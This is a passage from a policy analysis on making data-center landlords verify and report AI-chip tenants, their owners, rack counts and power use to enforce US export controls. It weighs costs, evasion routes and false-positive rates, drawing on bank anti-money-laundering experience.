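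The draft's rules for foreign resellers offer a rough model for neocloud tenants. A neocloud sells computing rather than reselling the landlord's space, but a lease could still require it to run a customer identification program and provide a copy within ten days of a request. The draft's 30-day limit for ending the relationship is less suitable for leases, because a hurried eviction can scatter the evidence.

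### An illustration: a tenant with 5 megawatts

This design is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it. A neocloud wants to lease a hall with 5 megawatts of IT capacity from a wholesale landlord that controls the loading dock. The hall is well above the 1-megawatt trigger, so the tenant must make a declaration.

At signing, the tenant names its beneficial owners, its ultimate parent, the legal owner of the chips and any lender with a claim on them. It declares 30 GB200 racks, which hold 2,160 chips with a total of 86.4 million TPP. At 132 kilowatts each, the racks can draw 3.96 megawatts. Storage, network equipment and ordinary servers add 0.6 megawatts, for an expected peak of 4.56 megawatts. The tenant says it will rent out the chips and gives the registration number of its cloud business. It also files a statement with the regulator, but not the landlord, on how much computing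 it will provide to restricted companies. It would reach the American limit at 300 chips, or just over four of its 30 racks.

The landlord verifies the company and its owners against official registers and blacklists, and asks the regulator whether the cloud registration is genuine. When the racks arrive, the landlord counts them and records their serial numbers, which is manageable because there are only 30 and each needs its own connection to the cooling water. The landlord sends the serial numbers to the manufacturer, which confirms that it sold those racks to this tenant. Finally, the landlord compares the meter readings with the declared load.

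The count is needed because the meter alone could miss three added racks. The hall has 0.44 megawatts to spare, enough for three more racks, and 33 racks running at 90 percent of their rated power would draw slightly less than 30 racks at full power. The three added racks would hold 216 chips, with a combined 8.6 million TPP.

**What triggers a new check.** Some of these changes should come from the tenant and others from the landlord's own records:

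- A new owner reaches 25 percent or takes control, or the ultimate parent changes.
- Another company moves equipment or staff into the hall.
- Any rack of AI chips arrives or leaves.
- The load goes above the declared peak, or stays below half of it for 30 days after the planned start date.
- The United States or the host country blacklists the tenant, its parent or the owner of the chips.

The tenant would have to give ten working days' notice before removing a rack, and the landlord would forward the notice to the regulator the same day. This would give an inspector time to record the serial numbers and the destination. A broken rack might have to be removed sooner, so the regulator could approve repairs by email.

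Once a year, the landlord reports to the regulator the tenant's name and owners, the declared and counted chips, the contracted power and the highest load. It reports any unexplained removal of chips or refusal to allow a count within two working days. The tenant separately reports its large customers and any training run above a government threshold. The regulator can then compare the two reports and add up the chips that a tenant keeps with different landlords.

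The landlord keeps its usual rights over unpaid rent and physical danger, but only the regulator can order a suspension over who is using the chips. The regulator should first order the tenant to cut off the suspect customer, because the tenant can do that without disturbing anyone else. If the tenant refuses, the regulator can order the landlord to switch off the hall and lock the doors for up to 14 days, but needs a court's approval for longer. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, 14 days would cost the tenant about $1.45 million in revenue, so the law would have to protect the landlord from claims for damages when it obeys the order.

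BIS doesn't clearly have the power now to order a foreign landlord to turn off the electricity. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule lets BIS inform a company that particular chips pose an unacceptable risk and therefore need a license, but that requirement restricts exports and transfers.

The design would catch missing racks, false leases and changes of ownership reasonably well, but it would do little against a tenant that lied about its customers.

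### Who should hold the duty?

In this illustration, the landlord and the tenant share the work. A law could instead put it all on the landlord, or mostly on the chip owner or the tenant's cloud business.

| | Landlord alone | Chip owner, with the landlord confirming site and power | Tenant's cloud business, with the landlord checking its registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts the chips | Landlord, if it has access | Owner; the landlord checks whether the figure is plausible | Nobody, unless registration requires it |
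| Who identifies remote users | Nobody | Owner, if the law asks for them | Cloud business |
| Chips used only by their owner | Included | Included | Missed |
| Chips in the owner's own building | Missed | Included, but without a landlord's confirmation | Included if the owner sells computing |
| Easiest way to cheat | Deceive the landlord about customers | Understate the chips and spread them across sites | Claim not to sell computing |

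**The duty could fall on the landlord alone.** A regulator can find the landlord, since a building can't leave the country and its owner normally has local staff and assets, while the tenant may be a new company with a rented address. But the landlord would be responsible for facts it has no way of learning. The duty would also be weakest in powered shells, where the landlord may have no meter or key. A chip owner could avoid the duty altogether by buying a building.

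In September 2024, BIS proposed a reporting duty for chip owners. American companies would have reported every quarter if they acquired, developed or came into possession of a large computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The duty covered clusters with fast network links between machines and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second. Companies conducting training runs above 10²⁶ operations would also have had to report them. The proposal carried out part of Biden's AI order, and it lapsed after Trump revoked that order.

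The cluster proposal applied regardless of who owned the building, so it had no gap for colocation. But its threshold was very high. At eight-bit speeds, it equals about 50,500 H100s, which need some 64 megawatts, or 20,000 GB200 chips, which need about 37 megawatts. The tenant in the illustration has about a ninth of that computing power. BIS's 2026 limit for restricted companies is about 1/67 of the cluster threshold, so a reporting rule meant to support that limit would need a much lower threshold.

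The word "possession" could also have caused the same problem as in the 2026 rule, because a landlord might be said to possess the machines in its halls. A new version should name the legal owner of the chips, or the firm that operates them if the owner is only a lender or leasing company.

A duty on owners has the obvious weakness of relying on self-reporting, but confirmation from the landlord can partly make up for it. If an owner reported 500 H100s while its hall drew 3 megawatts, far more than those chips would need, the regulator would have reason to question the report. The landlord would have to send its confirmation straight to the regulator, because an owner willing to understate its chips might also edit the landlord's letter.

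**The tenant's cloud business.** The Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comments on cloud resellers support this choice. The coalition noted that the owner of the underlying infrastructure may have no reason to hold a final customer's contact or payment details, and that resellers guard their customer lists as valuable business information. It wanted the department to divide responsibilities according to who has which information. That reasoning applies even more to a landlord, which has no part in selling computing.

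A registration check would be simple for the landlord, which would only have to look up the tenant on an official list before letting it move in. That list would have to exist first, and its value would depend on whether the regulator inspects the firms on it. Speedmatrix might well have qualified as a registered cloud business, in which case its landlord would have met the requirement without learning about Alibaba.

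A sensible law would require the chip owner to report its chips and any business that sells computing to identify its customers. The landlord would confirm the site, the power and the registration. Putting the whole duty on the landlord makes sense only as a fallback, for instance when the chip owner is a foreign company the regulator can't reach.

A tenant could still avoid the customer checks by claiming to use all its chips itself. The landlord can rarely disprove this, but its records of cable orders and visitors may give the regulator reason to question the claim.

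## Whether the duties would be worth their cost

Requiring landlords to confirm who their large tenants are, how many AI chips they house and how much power they draw would probably be worth the cost. Requiring them to keep restricted companies from using those chips remotely would not, because landlords would pay for checks that can't detect such use. Even the cheaper duty would miss a large share of AI chips, which are in buildings without a landlord, and more could move there.

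### Kraakman's four conditions

The standard test for making one party answer for another's misconduct comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, considered cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. He used "gatekeeper liability" for liability imposed on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. A landlord fits this description because it can withhold space and power. The test has four conditions:

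- Penalties on the wrongdoer can't deter the misconduct by themselves.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to step in.
- The gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever other options the wrongdoer has.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to do this at a reasonable cost.

A penalty deters a company if its size times the chance of punishment exceeds what the company gains by breaking the law. Suppose a neocloud can earn $20 million by renting chips unlawfully to a Chinese company and has a one in ten chance of punishment. The penalty would have to exceed $200 million, which a young company with borrowed chips could not pay. The first condition therefore holds for many small and foreign tenants, but not for a tenant like Microsoft, which can pay a large fine and has many staff within reach of American courts.

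A government could also raise the chance of punishment by hiring more inspectors. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the November rule does not establish how much diversion new licenses would stop, as opposed to better enforcement of existing controls. The same doubt applies to a duty on landlords. In the $20 million example, doubling the chance of punishment would halve the necessary penalty without involving a landlord.

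The second condition used to be easily met, because a landlord collects the same rent whether or not its tenant's chips are lawful. By late 2026, lenders and the threat of blacklisting had given landlords a reason to care. Bridge, for example, removed Megaspeed without a public legal order. But these pressures encourage landlords to evict quickly, so the law would do more good by requiring them to notify a regulator.

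Landlords mostly fail the third condition. A landlord that controls its loading dock can stop a shipment of servers, at least until an inspector arrives, and any honest landlord can expose a forged lease. But a landlord can't stop a restricted company from logging on without knowing that the company is a user. A refused tenant may also find another building, though this is harder than usual now. Shah and Feldman report that data-center vacancies have been near zero for three years.

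Whether the cost is reasonable depends on the duty. If a landlord spent 40 hours on a 1-megawatt tenant's ownership records and a rack count, at an assumed $100 an hour, the work would cost $4,000. That is about 0.25% of the tenant's annual rent, which is at least $1.56 million. To identify remote users, the landlord would need the tenant's customer records and would still have to trust that they were accurate.

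Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers, who can block misconduct, from whistleblowers, who can only disclose it. A landlord can't reliably block or disclose misconduct that happens through remote access. It could do both when the misconduct involves the presence or removal of chips, but disclosure is cheaper and does less damage when the landlord is wrong.

### How much of the world's AI computing landlords house

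Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* has the best figures for data-center capacity, and CRN's *Data Center Market Share Face-Off* breaks down the same data in more detail. "Hyperscalers" here are the world's largest cloud and internet companies. The last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

| Share of all data-center capacity | 2018 | End of 2025 | 2031 forecast |
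|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies' own sites | 56% | 32% | 19% |
| Hyperscalers' own sites | 12% | 26% | 40% |
| Colocation, without hyperscalers | 22% | 20% | 14% |
| Sites that hyperscalers lease | 10% | 22% | 27% |
| All landlords | 32% | 42% | 41% |

The split between owned and leased sites is slightly uncertain. Synergy Research Group puts almost 60 percent of hyperscale capacity in owned buildings, while the shares in CRN work out to 54 percent. If the higher figure is right, landlords would have about 40 percent of all capacity in 2025.

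Landlords' share of total data-center capacity should barely change by 2031, but hyperscalers should rent more of what landlords have. They took less than a third of landlords' capacity in 2018 and just over half in 2025, and the forecast implies about two-thirds in 2031. A government can already find and fine most of these companies, so checking them through a landlord adds little.

Shah and Feldman estimate that colocation has roughly a fifth of global computing capacity, but they give no method. Their estimate matches Synergy's 20 percent and is probably based on it. Synergy's figure leaves out the halls that hyperscalers lease, which may be why Pilz and Heim's older estimate of 30 to 50 percent was higher. It also covers every kind of computing, counting a megawatt of email servers the same as a megawatt of Blackwell chips, so it doesn't measure colocation's share of AI chips.

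The best data on AI chips covers who owns them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, measured in H100 equivalents, at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch counts chips rented by an AI developer as the cloud company's, and it doesn't identify who owns the buildings that house them.

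Epoch AI has no complete breakdown of the other 29 percent, but it considers neoclouds probably the most important group after the hyperscalers. The largest neocloud, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data-center capacity. Other owners include Chinese companies, AI developers, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use. The standard figures for China exclude smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

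Combining the two datasets gives a very rough estimate of landlords' share of the world's AI computing power. If the five companies lease the same proportion of their AI capacity as hyperscalers lease of their total capacity, their leased halls hold about 28 to 33 percent of the world's AI computing power. The share for all landlords would then be between 28 percent, if they house none of the other 29 percent, and 62 percent, if they house all of it. If they house half of it, their share would be between 43 and 47 percent. The real figure could be outside even the 28 to 62 percent range, because the largest AI sites may be leased less often than ordinary ones, and Synergy counts more companies as hyperscalers than Epoch AI's five.

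A law that exempted those five companies would cover at most 29 percent of AI computing power, and less in practice, because some of the remaining chips are in China or in their owners' buildings. But most of the trouble probably doesn't involve the exempt chips. Megaspeed's reported 136,000 GPUs, for example, would be in the 29 percent.

### Where tenants could go instead

Export controls have already shifted AI chips between countries. According to National Law Review, demand for advanced chips fell in China as BIS tightened its controls, and rose in nearby countries where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers. Much of this appeared to be legal at the time, so a tenant may well move to avoid a new duty even if it has done nothing wrong.

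| Way around the duty | Shared records that could catch it | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller holdings at several landlords | A register that adds up each owner's chips across sites | Holdings too small to declare |
| Leases through intermediary companies | Ultimate parents, lenders and chip serial numbers | False owners and private agreements |
| A site the chip owner builds | Sales records and electricity connections | Chips bought secondhand, and any later removal |
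| A country without the duty | Export licenses, and serial numbers shared between countries | Chips that no participating country has recorded |

In the illustrative design, a tenant has to declare its chips above 1 megawatt, or above 50 kilowatts per rack. A company that kept 0.9 megawatts of H100s with each of three landlords, in racks below 50 kilowatts, could have about 2,100 chips, nearly three times the American computing limit, without declaring any of them. A regulator could find this company if every landlord reported the names and parent companies of tenants above, say, 100 kilowatts, but it would also receive many reports on ordinary businesses.

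Some splitting may be lawful. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether those sites count as linked, because the American limit combines computing power only across linked sites. Two unlinked sites could each provide 11 million TPP to the same Chinese customer without exceeding the limit. A register would show the combined total, but the regulator might have no breach to pursue.

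Intermediary companies are harder to deal with, because someone can control a company without owning it. Holland & Knight notes that BIS seems to expect suppliers to look at who controls a data center's customers as well as who owns them. An ownership register would not have connected Megaspeed to Alibaba, its lender and largest customer, but a list of lenders might have. Serial numbers also help, because if two companies declare the same server, at least one declaration is wrong or out of date.

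A landlord duty would not cover sites that chip owners build for themselves. John Dinsdale, chief analyst at Synergy, told CRN that the capacity of companies' own data centers had stayed roughly constant but was now getting a boost from AI servers. Construction takes time and capital, so a small company under suspicion is unlikely to escape the duty quickly by building its own site, but a large one could. This gap is another reason to put the main reporting duty on the chip owner.

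The November rule offers some protection against moves to other countries. It lets BIS require licenses for additional destinations, according to National Law Review. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or blacklist companies there. These threats might persuade a government to adopt a landlord duty, but they would do little about chips already in a country that refused.

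### Ten breaches among 2,000 tenants

A check on tenants can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the tenants it flags. Take a hypothetical country with 2,000 large tenants, of which 10 are in breach. A check based on ownership, deliveries and power flags 80 percent of the tenants in breach and 5 percent of the rest:

- **Correct flags:** 80 percent of 10 is 8.
- **Wrong flags:** 5 percent of 1,990 is about 100.

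A flagged tenant therefore has only about a 7 percent chance of being in breach. That is roughly 15 times the chance for a tenant picked at random, so the check is very useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but a flag alone does not justify eviction.

If landlords automatically evicted every flagged tenant, about 100 innocent firms would lose their data halls. If each firm had 1,000 H100s earning a combined $48,000 a day, a 30-day interruption would cost the firms about $144 million in total. Two tenants in breach would not be flagged and would keep their space, and the eight caught could move their servers before anyone recorded the serial numbers.

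Further inquiry is much cheaper. At 40 hours each, 108 inquiries would take about 4,300 hours, or two to three people working for a year. If the inquiries confirmed 90 percent of the real breaches and wrongly implicated 2 percent of the innocent tenants, the regulator would be left with about seven tenants in breach and two innocent ones. It could then reasonably consider suspending them, with a hearing for each.

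The second check has to use different evidence, such as a count of the racks or the tenant's customer records. If unusual cooling equipment distorted the first power reading, a second reading would have the same error.

Nobody knows how many tenants are in breach, and that number matters as much as the accuracy of the check. If 100 of the 2,000 tenants were in breach, the same check would produce 80 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. Random inspections would help estimate the number, but slowly. Finding no breaches at 100 randomly chosen tenants would suggest only that the true rate was probably below about 3 percent.

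### What bank checks cost and catch

Banks provide decades of evidence on customer checks, and much of it is discouraging. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of its members' money-laundering controls. Nineteen banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, about 4 percent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. If that rate applied to all the reports, roughly one alert in 625 led to a follow-up.

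The institute wanted lighter rules, and follow-up is an imperfect measure of a report's usefulness because investigators can search old reports years later. Still, judging by the numbers, a regulator should probably decide what it can investigate before telling landlords what to report.

The evidence on results is even less favourable. Ronald Pol, a researcher on financial crime, estimated in 2020 that money-laundering controls worldwide affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. Estimates of criminal money are very uncertain, and this one leaves out crimes the controls deterred. Still, collecting customers' names may not stop determined wrongdoers.

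Landlords can check AI chips more easily than banks can check money. Money can pass through several countries in a day and leaves nothing physical to inspect, while 30 racks of AI chips are heavy, use megawatts of power and have serial numbers. Landlords would lose this advantage if they tried to vet their tenants' remote users, because they would have neither hardware to inspect nor the transaction records that banks have.

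### BitRiver

The United States has also sanctioned a company that housed other people's computers. In April 2022, the Treasury Department blacklisted BitRiver and ten of its Russian subsidiaries. BitRiver ran large sites in Russia where customers could install cryptocurrency-mining machines and buy power for them. The department justified the sanctions by saying that such companies helped Russia earn money from its natural resources.

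The sanctions quickly affected the owners of machines hosted by BitRiver. Bloomberg reported at the time that Compass Mining, an American company that had placed its customers' machines with BitRiver, ended the relationship and tried to sell about $30 million worth of equipment in Siberia. Moving or selling the machines risked dealing with a blacklisted company, but the owners would lose income if they left them there. BitRiver kept operating in Russia, where it had local customers and electricity.

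This penalized the landlord but did not require it to check tenants, so it is no evidence that such checks work. It suggests that blacklisting a landlord can cut it off from American business without closing its data halls, and that foreign tenants may bear much of the burden. A government that blacklisted a landlord in Malaysia would lose a cooperative source of information about the chips there.

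### Costs to landlords and tenants

Small landlords would probably pay proportionally more than large ones. When the U.S. Government Accountability Office examined 11 banks in 2020, it found that anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses, compared with less than 1 percent for each of the three largest. If each landlord needed one compliance officer at an assumed $150,000 a year, a landlord with five large tenants would pay $30,000 per tenant, while one with 100 would pay $1,500.

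A high threshold would exempt landlords that house only ordinary servers, and an official search tool for company ownership would save the rest some work. Landlords may bear much of the cost even without a new duty, because the November rule already gives suppliers reason to ask many of the same questions. A standard form that both the supplier and the regulator accepted could even save a small landlord money.

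Such duties would be easier to impose on cloud providers than on colocation operators, because fewer companies control more of the cloud market. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the global infrastructure-as-a-service market. Synergy Research Group tracks more than 320 colocation companies. But a single country may have few enough sites to make the duties manageable. Malaysia, for example, has 55 data-center projects in operation.

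**Trade secrets.** Competitors who saw a list of a neocloud's chips, lenders and sites would learn how much it can sell and how it pays for growth. Those competitors may include its landlord. In a report to President Macron, French AI experts raised a similar concern about the American cloud proposal, according to Allison and Triolo.

Filing directly with the regulator would keep these details from the landlord. Allison and Triolo suggest a similar arrangement for the cloud, in which AI developers would report to their own governments and cloud companies would confirm only that the reports had been made. Governments could then share selected information under agreed rules. Allies might accept this more readily than reports to Washington, though a Malaysian tenant might still worry about what its government would pass on.

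The Commerce Department never finalised the American cloud rule, although Allison and Triolo had thought complaints from companies and allies were unlikely to derail it. A similar rule for landlords therefore can't count on political support either.

**A central register would attract spies.** Shah and Feldman warn that someone with access to a shared data center could plant a device near another tenant's servers or replace parts inside them. That person could use a register of AI tenants to choose which building to target. Leaving out floor plans and security arrangements would reduce the harm. The regulator could also keep serial numbers and addresses in separate databases, though it would still need some way to connect them.

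The locations of many large AI data centers are already public. Epoch AI maps them, though its map covers only a minority of the world's AI computing power. A stolen register would therefore do harm mainly by revealing smaller sites and the names of their tenants. Separate national registers would limit what any one theft could reveal, but would make it harder to notice when a company moved its chips abroad.

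**Landlords might refuse lawful foreign tenants.** When vacancies are scarce, a landlord can turn away a Chinese-owned applicant and lease the space to someone else. If the law punishes it for accepting the wrong tenant but not for refusing a lawful one, refusal is the safe choice. Banks have faced a similar incentive. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office estimated that about 80 percent of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Some of the account holders were presumably criminals, so the estimate doesn't measure how many honest customers lost their accounts.

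Refusing every tenant with Chinese owners or customers would go well beyond what the American rule requires. A law could protect landlords that carry out the required checks, and let an applicant whose status is unclear seek a decision from the regulator before signing a lease. Neither measure would force a landlord to accept an applicant it simply found inconvenient. The regulator could at least collect figures on refusals and look for landlords that reject nearly everyone from one country.

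**Landlords could face penalties for things they can't see.** The law should penalise a landlord for skipping a required check or giving a false answer, but not for failing to discover a remote user. Bank regulation offers a precedent. In 2021 Britain's financial regulator fined HSBC about $85 million for weaknesses in its system for monitoring transactions, without having to prove that the bank took part in money laundering. General Prohibition Ten would still apply to a landlord that knew of a violation.

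A landlord can reduce a duty to follow a procedure to paperwork by copying the tenant's chip count onto a form and signing it. To catch this, the regulator would need to recount the racks at some halls each year without warning the landlord or the tenant. If a landlord had signed for 30 racks without counting them and the inspector found 20, the landlord would have to explain the difference.
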